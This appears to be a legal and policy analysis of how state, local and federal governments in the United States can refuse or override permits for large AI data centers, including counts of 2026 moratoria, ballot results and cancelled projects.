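The state legislature is the least vulnerable to a legal challenge based on motive. It holds the police power and can ban a dangerous activity openly, so a wish to stop AI training does not make its law invalid. Motive matters if the Constitution forbids the purpose, such as protecting local companies from competition or punishing speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a former New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to stop doing business with it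 because of its views. An AI company could bring a similar claim if officials blocked its permits because they disliked the political content of its chatbot's answers.

A town has only the zoning powers that the state gives it. New York lets towns zone to promote the health, safety, morals or general welfare "of the community," which is an awkward basis for preventing a global catastrophe. The state's courts also hold that zoning concerns how land is used, not who owns it. If the campus would make as much noise and use as much water as an ordinary data center, a town cannot easily justify accepting one and refusing the other.

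But towns can exclude a whole industry for reasons within their zoning powers. In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), New York's highest court let two towns use zoning to ban fracking. One of them, Dryden, is in the same county as Lansing. Many opponents of fracking cared about climate change as well as local roads and wells, but the bans were still valid land-use decisions.

A state agency has the least freedom because it must apply the standards in each permit's statute. In 2022, New York's environmental department refused to renew the air permit for the gas plant that powers Greenidge's bitcoin mine because the plant's emissions conflicted with the state's climate law. A judge ruled in 2024 that the department could refuse a permit on that ground but had acted arbitrarily in this case, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *State Supreme Court Judge Issues Ruling in Greenidge’s Lawsuit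 Against DEC*.

Greenidge won because the department had wrongly denied it a chance to justify its emissions, though the company called the result a defeat for "transparent political bias," as quoted in ABC News' *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine*. An official who refused an air permit to prevent the training of a dangerous model would be in a worse position than the department, because air pollution law does not mention that danger.

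A state's motive can also matter in federal preemption. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal government regulates the safety of nuclear power plants, while states decide whether they need the electricity and can afford it. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because California said it was worried about cost, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down. The Court declined to look for the state's "true motive," but it added that federal law would have preempted a moratorium based on safety.

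The justices disagreed more sharply in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining, which federal law leaves to the states on private land. A company that owned a huge deposit argued that legislators' real concern was radiation from processing the ore, which federal law controls. The company lost 6-3. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, refused to examine legislators' motives, partly because different legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons. The other three justices in the majority agreed that the ban was valid but did not join his broader argument about motive. The dissenters thought Virginia should not be able to use its control over mining to regulate radiation from processing, a federal matter.

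Congress has not given the federal government exclusive control over AI safety, so these cases do not currently threaten either a permit pause or a training ban. If Congress did, a ban justified by the danger of AI would probably be preempted. A permit refusal based on water or electricity would have a strong defense under *Pacific Gas and Electric*, even if everyone suspected another reason. *Virginia Uranium* would also support the refusal, as long as states kept control of land and water.

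The best argument for striking down a permit refusal with a hidden purpose is that such refusals let local governments evade the limits on their delegated power. If a town can stop AI training by citing noise that it tolerates from a factory, its limited zoning authority becomes authority over anything that needs a building. Courts sometimes reject false explanations. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed that the official reason for it was contrived.

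On the other hand, a water shortage is just as serious when a board member also fears AI. If a court struck down a well-supported permit refusal because she had voiced that fear, the board could hold another hearing, leave AI out and refuse again. The developer would gain a few months, and other officials would learn not to state their reasons.

The second argument is stronger when the town has good evidence of a local problem and treats similar projects alike, and a court should then uphold the decision despite what she said. If the water study shows plenty of water, or the town has just approved a warehouse that makes as much noise, her remark helps explain an otherwise unreasonable decision, and the developer has a good chance of winning.

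Little in the record suggests that New York's stated reasons for the pause were a pretext. Hochul defended it by citing utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*), and the state's study covers the same subjects. A challenger could point out that Hochul announced safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center operators in September (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*), and that Gonzalez sponsored both the data center bill and the vetoed bill on AI warnings. But an official can worry about both AI and electricity costs, and neither fact suggests that the concern about costs was insincere.

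## West Virginia's 2025 law and the federal response: who can overrule a refusal

A developer that loses before a county board, a utility or a water authority can ask a higher government to step in. A state can do so easily because it gives local governments their powers and can take them back. The federal government needs an act of Congress that covers the subject, and Congress has never passed a general law on where data centers may go. West Virginia has overruled its local governments almost completely for large sites. Federal regulators have tried to speed up grid connections but have left land, construction and retail electricity to the states.

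### What West Virginia took from its counties

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, covers what the state calls high impact data centers. According to the state's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), a project generally qualifies if it has at least 90 megawatts of computing equipment and enters service on or after July 1, 2025. A project can include multiple facilities on multiple parcels.

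The developer compares its plans with the definition and notifies the state. The secretary of commerce must certify a qualifying project within 14 days. The certification statute requires no public hearing and gives the secretary no power to reject a qualifying project over its effects on neighbors. Anything the developer identifies as confidential business information is exempt from the state's public records law.

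Certification ends most local control, under a separate part of the state code, West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*.

| Subject | What counties and cities lose | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Zoning, noise, lighting, viewshed and development rules | No local rules |
| Construction | Building permits, inspections and code enforcement | The State Building Code |
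| Licenses and taxes | Local license requirements | Property, sales and business taxes at ordinary rates |
| Services | A city's right to consent to certain tax-financing districts | Utility charges and fees for services such as fire and police |

The 90-megawatt threshold has the opposite effect from that of a typical moratorium, which exempts small sites and blocks large ones. A West Virginia county can still use zoning to refuse a 20-megawatt data center, but not a frontier training cluster that the state has certified.

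The law gives the same protection to certified microgrid districts, where on-site power plants can supply the data centers. Evan Hansen, a Democratic delegate, warned that these plants could run on coal, gas or nuclear power. He tried to amend the bill to keep local zoning but failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New West Va. Law Grants Sweeping Exemptions to Attract Data Centers*.

Local water systems may lose some freedom too. Under the law, a utility "shall enter into a contract" with the developer for each service, at rates based on cost and under the rules of the state's utility commission. A developer could argue that this clause obliges a city to supply water. The city could reply that the clause governs the contract's price and form, and does not require the city to sell water it lacks.

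Developers still need state environmental permits, so opponents now focus on the state. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* reports that residents and environmental groups in Tucker County have appealed to state regulators and the courts for more information about the proposed Ridgeline data center. Supporters of the law told the broadcaster that a single state standard gives developers clear and predictable rules.

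The legislature also cited national security, pointing to competition with China and calling the concentration of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, a vulnerability. It found that the effects of data centers on energy, the environment and the economy cross local borders. Those cross-border effects are a fair reason for a state to set the rules for power supply, but a weaker reason for removing local noise limits, because noise mostly affects people nearby and the override sets no statewide limit to replace the local ones.

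A county would have little chance of overturning the law in federal court. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution lets a state change or withdraw its localities' powers as it pleases. The remaining route is political, and a bill in the 2026 session would have restored local control over certified data centers, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation. The override was still in the state code in August 2026.

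### Montana's right to compute and Missoula's moratorium

Montana has left local rules in place but made some of them harder to defend. The governor signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a government action that restricts the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to restrictions on constitutional rights. The act covers counties and cities as well as state agencies, and applies to ordinances and permits.

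Missoula County adopted Montana's first data center moratorium in July 2026, as Brown reported in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*. A developer challenging the moratorium under the act would first have to persuade a court that the act covers construction. The act defines government actions as those that restrict "the common or intended use" of computing resources by their owner or the owner's guests. Missoula could argue that the moratorium stops a company from constructing a building but does not limit how the company uses chips it already has. The developer could answer that the act defines computing resources to include infrastructure, and that listing permits as government actions would make little sense if the act excluded data center permits.

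If the act applies, the county's best defense is an exception that legislators wrote for data centers, which treats preventing or ending "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure" as a compelling interest. A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right the public shares. Constant noise and diesel fumes could qualify, but higher electricity bills and general worry about AI probably would not.

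The act bases the right to compute partly on the property rights in Article II, section 3 of the state constitution, but the same section guarantees a clean and healthful environment. Missoula County could therefore also argue that protecting an aquifer or the air is at least as important as protecting computing.

Besides a good reason, the act requires that no less restrictive measure would work. A noise limit, a larger setback or a cap on generator hours might protect neighbors without stopping every project. A general moratorium would therefore be very hard to defend under the act, while specific limits would have a much better chance. No court appears to have decided whether the act applies to moratoriums.

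Missoula may still have stronger basic authority than Hill County, Texas, had. Montana law lets county commissioners adopt interim zoning for up to a year as an emergency measure if they are studying the problem or intend to.

Montana's act would not prevent the state from banning AI training. It protects computing only "for lawful purposes," and a later legislature could make training above a certain size unlawful or repeal the act. The act would be more useful to a company fighting a state agency that tried to restrict training without clear instructions from the legislature. An earlier version of the bill required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but legislators replaced that with a requirement for a risk management policy.

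### Protecting local control

Some state leaders have moved toward protecting local refusals. In December 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has called for a ban in rural neighborhoods. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced her statewide permit pause, she also ordered the state's economic development agency to write a framework that towns could use in negotiations with technology companies. Brown reported that the framework would cover infrastructure, child care investments, direct payments and labor standards.

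A negotiating framework helps a town get more money from a project it is willing to accept. A law that confirms the town's right to refuse can also protect it from a developer's lawsuit over its authority. The next legislature can change either statute. Only a home rule provision in the state constitution is harder to remove, and many of those provisions still let the legislature override local rules on matters of statewide concern.

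State legislatures have been more active on electricity costs. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, 27 states were considering bills on very large power customers in April 2026, and most of the bills would make data centers pay for the equipment they need.

### The line between federal and state power over electricity

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides control of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales of power for resale). States regulate retail sales to final users, local distribution lines and power plants.

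A data center falls under both federal and state authority. Suppose a company wants 500 megawatts for a training cluster near Columbus, Ohio. Federal law governs the use of the high-voltage network managed by PJM, the regional grid operator. State law governs the company's contract with AEP Ohio, the local utility, including the minimum charges and collateral that Ohio's commission approved. A local government decides whether to approve the building. In most of Texas, FERC has very little authority because the state's main grid is largely separate from the grids in the rest of the country.

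On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take over a much larger part of this process. He proposed standard federal procedures for connecting any new load above 20 megawatts to the transmission system and wanted final action by April 30, 2026. Customers would put down deposits, show that their projects were ready and pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they caused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) summarizes the Energy Department's four legal arguments:

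- Fair access to transmission requires minimum terms for connecting large loads.
- These connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC regulates.
- The proposal would leave the states' authority over retail sales alone.
- Excluding large loads would conflict with the main purpose of the Federal Power Act.

The proposal borrowed heavily from FERC's rules for connecting power plants. Power plants usually connect to sell wholesale electricity, which is plainly a federal matter, whereas a data center connects to consume electricity, usually as a retail customer. A court would have to decide whether to treat the data center's connection as part of transmission or as part of the retail sale. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so FERC could not expect a judge to accept its answer simply because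 it was reasonable.

FERC had never claimed authority over retail customers' connections, and the national association of state utility regulators had cautioned the agency beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

### The six orders of June 2026

FERC missed Wright's deadline and then took a narrower approach. On June 18, 2026, it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, with a preliminary finding that their rules appeared unreasonable because they lacked adequate provisions for large loads. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would fix them, with a possible extension of up to 90 days.

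FERC named five subjects for reform: faster studies, protection of other customers from costs, sites that share a connection with a power plant, service for customers willing to cut their use, and joint studies of data centers and nearby generators. For PJM, FERC suggested that a timely study would take 60 to 90 days and that a large load could reasonably be defined as 50 megawatts or more.

PJM clearly needed new rules. It expected peak demand in its region to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 gigawatts of that increase, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

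FERC's legal theory in the PJM order is narrower than Wright's. FERC claims exclusive authority over how a grid operator studies requests for transmission service, because the study determines which upgrades the network needs, and the cost of those upgrades goes into federal transmission rates. The customer is usually the local utility, which requests the service on behalf of the data center. FERC could therefore speed up the study without taking over the data center's contract.

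The orders also confirm three powers that the states keep. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) lists them:

- the specific terms of retail sales to large loads
- which companies may sell retail electricity in the state, including to large loads
- siting decisions and construction for the large-load project

The first protects terms like Ohio's minimum charges. The second lets a state stop a developer from buying power from anyone but the local utility. The third leaves zoning votes and building permits outside the federal proceeding. FERC had also recognized the states' exclusive authority over where generators are built in its December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants in PJM, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A state can therefore still refuse the power plant as well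 as the data center.

*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash." Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would solve the problems if the operators failed to do so. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

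The orders cover nearly two-thirds of the electricity load served at FERC-regulated rates, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They do not apply to most of Texas, or to the parts of the South and West without a regional operator, such as the area around Tucson. The law firm White & Case pointed out that FERC left Wright's original request open and could still act in those regions.

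### PJM's rejected plan and the November filings

FERC soon applied the same boundary against PJM, a grid operator that feared data centers would arrive faster than new power plants. In January 2026, PJM's board endorsed a policy called *connect and manage*. Some new large loads could connect sooner, but in a shortage PJM could reduce their power before it called on other customers who had agreed to cut back. A developer that brought enough new generation would avoid this risk.

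In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. It found that curtailing large loads without matching generation intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The decision left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

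The ruling helped data center companies by preventing PJM from imposing its plan across its 13 states. But it also strengthened the legal position of a state that wants to impose such a condition itself, as Texas has. If several PJM states adopt different versions, a developer may face a more complicated set of rules than the one FERC rejected.

The operators' main responses came in November, and five operators had tariff proposals by November 19 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's review would take much longer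 than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested, but studying loads and power plants together might prevent one project's results from disrupting another's.

Finishing a study faster does not add grid capacity. Under a federal deadline, developers in Ohio might have learned sooner that AEP Ohio could not serve them until around 2031 and gone elsewhere. Those who stayed would still have had to wait for the new transmission line.

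### What the executive orders can do

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law or a zoning vote without authority from Congress or the Constitution. President Trump's July 2025 order on data centers mostly stays within that limit. It aims to speed up federal reviews and offer financial support for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, cost at least $500 million or protect national security. MultiState concluded that the order does not override state permits, zoning or utility regulation.

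A second order, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also put at risk some federal grants to states with such laws. MultiState reported that Commerce's list had still not appeared by April 2026.

A training ban would be a natural target for that task force, unlike a water permit or zoning decision. The order directed White House advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The administration was therefore seeking national rules for AI models without asking Congress to take over local land use. A future proposal could still reach local land use through permitting reform, because the order doesn't define that term.

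### A preemption statute

Congress could overrule most local refusals. Its power over interstate commerce covers large data centers, which buy equipment and sell services across state lines. Congress has used this power for natural gas pipelines and cell towers. A FERC certificate lets a pipeline company take land by eminent domain. Towns keep their zoning power over cell towers but cannot use it to block wireless service altogether.

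The main legal obstacle to a federal override is that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on state laws authorizing sports betting for that reason. A statute that commanded counties to approve data centers would have the same defect. Congress could avoid it by giving developers a federal right to build under stated conditions. That right would displace any conflicting local rule.

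Small differences in wording can decide whether an override works. In 2005 Congress let FERC approve certain transmission lines if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court held that this covered a state that failed to act but not one that denied a permit. Congress amended the law in 2021 to cover denials. A data center statute with the original wording might override New York's permit pause but not a county's rejection of a rezoning.

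Congress has not passed such a law. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year halt on enforcing many state and local AI laws, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from the budget bill. Even if it had passed, the halt probably would not have affected ordinary zoning or water rules, because it concerned rules about AI models and systems. H.R. 10119 would instead protect local authority. Counties do not need the bill to keep their current powers, but it could make it harder for a federal agency to claim that an older statute had already taken those powers away.

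### Section 253 of the telecommunications law

One such older statute is Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide telecommunications service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can override a requirement that violates it. The commission treats a rule that materially inhibits service as a prohibition, even if the rule is not an outright ban.

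A developer would have difficulty arguing under the act that a county blocks a modern communications network when it blocks a data center the network depends on. The act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. Training a model transforms data and does not carry anyone's messages. Serving a chatbot's users does not fit the definition much better, because the chatbot creates new text. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband internet access is an information service, not a telecommunications service.

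The Supreme Court has also read Section 253 narrowly when it affects a state's control over its local governments. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court let Missouri bar its cities from offering telecommunications services because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to intervene between a state and its subdivisions.

The section could help with one part of a project, its fiber connection. If a town refused to let a telecommunications company lay fiber along public roads, the company might get the refusal overturned, though towns keep the power to manage their roads and charge fair fees. Applying the same rule to a gigawatt data center served by that fiber would be a considerable stretch, and no court appears to have done so.

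### Building on federal land

Building on federal land is the most practical way to avoid a local zoning vote without a new statute. The Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress make rules for land the United States owns, and Congress has let several agencies lease that land to private companies. In *Ventura County v. Gulf Oil* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a California county could not require its own permit for oil drilling under a federal lease in a national forest.

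States keep more influence over environmental protection. The Supreme Court held in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) that California could require a permit for mining in a national forest, as long as the state used the permit to limit environmental harm and not to decide how the land should be used. So a state could still require an air permit for a data center's turbines.

When the federal government sets land aside for a purpose such as a military base, it also reserves the water that purpose requires. But in *United States v. New Mexico* (1978), the Supreme Court limited this right to the primary purposes of the reservation, so a private data center on a base would usually have to get water under state law. State law would also generally determine which utility could sell electricity to a private tenant.

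The federal government has begun to offer its own land for AI data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Davis-Monthan in Tucson. A developer there would not need a rezoning from the city, but it would face much the same questions about power and water as Project Blue did.

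### Emergency powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections, generation and deliveries of electricity in an emergency, which can include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy." In 2025 the department used this power to keep coal plants running past their planned closing dates. Orders that conflict with environmental law expire after 90 days, though the department can renew them.

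The section is a poor way to overrule a refusal. It does not mention zoning or water, and it exists to relieve electricity shortages, which connecting another gigawatt of demand would make worse. The department could more plausibly use it to keep a power plant open so that a data center already on the grid could continue running.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. The president could use it to move a favored company up the waiting list for turbines or transformers, which might save the company years. The company would still need permission to install the equipment.

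President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and asked agencies to recommend uses of these powers and of eminent domain. The declaration does not suspend state permit laws. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A claim of military need does not always succeed in court either. The Justice Department made such a claim when it tried to have the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi dismissed, and it failed.

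### Which refusals need an act of Congress

A single project can face several refusals that different governments have the power to overrule. A developer can also challenge any of these refusals in court by claiming that officials broke existing law, but the table leaves out those lawsuits.

| Refusal or delay | What a state can do | What the federal government could do in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
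| County rezoning denial or moratorium | Override it by statute, as West Virginia has | Offer federal land, but not reverse the decision |
| Slow study of the transmission grid | Press its utilities to act | Set rules and deadlines through FERC, except in most of Texas |
| Retail contract or tariff | Change the terms through its commission or legislature | Very little without a new statute |
| City's refusal of water | Require service by statute, within its constitution | Very little without a new statute |
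| Denial of a state air permit | Reconsider it under the same federal standards | Replace a state program that violates the Clean Air Act |
| Statewide permit pause | End it through the governor or legislature | Enforce federal deadlines where they apply |

A governor and legislature that want a training site can remove most local obstacles in one legislative session. If the state itself refuses, the developer has far fewer options, because only Congress could give it a general right to build there.

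Environmental permits are a partial exception because states issue many of them under federal law. For a major power plant covered by the Clean Air Act's main construction permit, an agency must grant or deny a complete application within one year. A developer in New York could try to use that deadline against the state's pause, but the pause covers incomplete applications, so the year might never start. If the year did run out, a court could order the state to decide, and the state could still deny the permit if the plant failed to meet the legal standards.

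## Do the refusals add up to a limit on frontier training?

Local opposition stopped far more data center investment in 2026 than in any earlier year, yet the largest training clusters kept running and several kept growing. A company that loses one site can usually build at another, enlarge one it already has or install better chips. It would quickly have fewer of these options if many governments refused permits at the same time, which became more likely during 2026.

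### How many places have said no

Published counts of local moratoria in 2026 range from 54 to 222. S&P Global (2026) reported the lowest count, 54, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) gave the National League of Cities' count of 76. *Pausing Progress?*, an article by the engineering trade group ACEC, cited 127 from Interconnected Capital's tracker.

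| Who counted | When | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April 2026 | 222 | Legal measures against data centers, solar, wind or batteries, including proposed and expired ones |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July 2026 | 54 | Local data center moratoria |
| National League of Cities | August 2026 | 76 | Local governments that adopted or attempted a data center moratorium or ban |
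| Interconnected Capital | Mid-2026 | 127 | Active restrictions |

Measures on solar, wind and batteries explain little of the gap between Bommarito's 222 entries and Interconnected Capital's 127, because about 207 of the 222 mention data centers. The bigger reasons are that Bommarito counted measures instead of places and included those that were not in force. The 222 measures come from a little over 180 local governments and a few states. According to Bommarito, 148 were in force in April and 24 were pending or proposed. The other 50 had expired, or officials had replaced or rescinded them. If data centers make up the same share of the measures in force, about 138 data center pauses were active that month, which is close to Interconnected Capital's count.

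The two lowest counts are almost certainly incomplete. Route Fifty also cites a Georgia Tech tracker showing that almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone had approved moratoria, equal to nearly three-quarters of the Bipartisan Policy Center's national total. The League's list of three permanent bans (Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri) omits Groton, Connecticut, and Lordstown, Ohio.

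Even 222 is small compared with the roughly 38,700 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. But the number is rising fast. Bommarito dated 59 measures to 2025 and 130 to the first four months of 2026. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

### The November 2026 ballots

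Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and took the restrictive side in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, far less than any frontier cluster needs. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers altogether. All seven votes in Illinois went against developers. A Wisconsin measure will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, a small fraction of the price of a gigawatt campus. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

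Not all of these votes are binding. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes advisory questions and votes on agreements with developers as well as bans. Towns with an active dispute were also the most likely to hold a vote, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI as voters' concerns.

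### Cancelled, delayed and moved projects

Estimates of blocked investment vary partly because some trackers count only cancellations and others also count delays. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts projects cancelled after sustained local opposition, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives Heatmap's figures for 2025. Relae, a climate consultancy, also counts cancellations, as McLaren reported in *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines blocked and delayed projects, as does the group's next quarterly report, which TechSpot covered in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

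| Source of the count | Period | Projects | Planned investment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, in Gizmodo | 2025 | 25 | Not given (at least 4.7 GW) | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |
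| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |

Of Relae's 16 cancellations, local governments denied seven and ruled out four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's value for the same quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap considers its figures an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

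Some published figures are also out of date. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) puts blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion as of August 2026. That looks like Data Center Watch's estimate for May 2024 to March 2025, which Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) cite in *The Infrastructure Divide*. The $64 billion matches Relae's figure by coincidence.

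Epoch AI (2025) estimates that an AI data center typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $260 billion in cancelled projects corresponds to about 9 gigawatts, or more if some developers left chips out of their announced budgets. The three largest American clusters have about 3.1 gigawatts of computing equipment combined.

Most of the cancelled capacity was probably years from operation and might never have been built. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that nearly all the cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Over six months of headlines about cancellations, their forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent, and their forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5 percent.

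Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells these forecasts, and they wrote in June, before the third-quarter cancellations and New York's pause. They also say that moratoria fall overwhelmingly in unimportant places, such as Maine, with under 5 megawatts planned. That figure evidently leaves out the $550 million project in Jay. Bommarito finds instead that moratoria cluster where developers have proposed very large campuses. Both claims can be true if most of those campuses were at an early stage. Later evidence supports Knuhtsen and colleagues' main point, since construction starts were still rising that fall, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.

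None of these totals counts relocated projects separately. In Northeastern University's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback*, Professor Aldrich says that developers facing organized resistance relocate instead of giving up. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers withdrawing before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a refusal, and then applying in a friendlier county or filing a new design. A tracker may therefore record a cancellation in one county even though the same computers will run in another.

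Moving to another site still takes time. Epoch AI's database includes sites that took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Searching for land and permits adds to that time.

### Which frontier sites lost

No local refusal appears to have closed an operating frontier cluster. Some of the largest clusters are in states with many moratoria.

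| Site | Moratoria in the state, April 2026 | Site's status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, New Albany | Ohio, 35 | Operating |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | Georgia, 24 | Operating |
| New Carlisle | Indiana, 11 | Operating and expanding |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Tennessee, 6 | Operating and expanding |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas, fewer than 3 | Operating |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish | Louisiana, fewer than 3 | Under construction |

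A town's moratorium applies only inside its borders, so Ohio can have 35 moratoria and still have a gigawatt campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined four Indiana counties with moratoria (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) and found no data centers in any of them.

Proposed sites have fared worse. These are the clearest losses among projects large enough for frontier training, or with backing from a company that does it:

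- The Digital Gateway in Virginia, planned at 3 gigawatts or more, ended in 2026. It had no announced AI tenant, and its developers have not publicly identified a replacement.
- La Osa in Arizona, planned at up to 1 gigawatt, lost its rezoning vote in August 2026. No replacement has emerged.
- In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a $1 billion campus with Meta's backing withdrew its rezoning request after the township adopted a six-month moratorium. Meta has since expanded its plans in Louisiana, but nothing ties that expansion to the loss in Michigan.

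The Stargate campus that Oracle plans in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is a better test, because the project had funding and a customer. The developers split its gas turbines into two power plants and asked for a limit on each just below the 250-ton federal threshold for nitrogen oxides. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need a new gas pipeline. In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

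Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. If they are right, permits will have delayed a frontier developer by about two years. The capacity stays at the site, and OpenAI can use other Stargate campuses in the meantime.

### The odds of losing everywhere

Suppose that each locality refuses a training site with probability 0.9 and decides independently of the others. A developer with 10 candidate sites loses all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. With 20 sites, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. The developer would need 29 candidates for a 95 percent chance of at least one approval. A company that plans to spend tens of billions of dollars can afford options on 29 parcels.

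A refusal rate of 0.9 is also higher than the evidence suggests. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation. At a rate of 0.5, a developer with 10 candidate sites would lose them all about once in 1,000 attempts.

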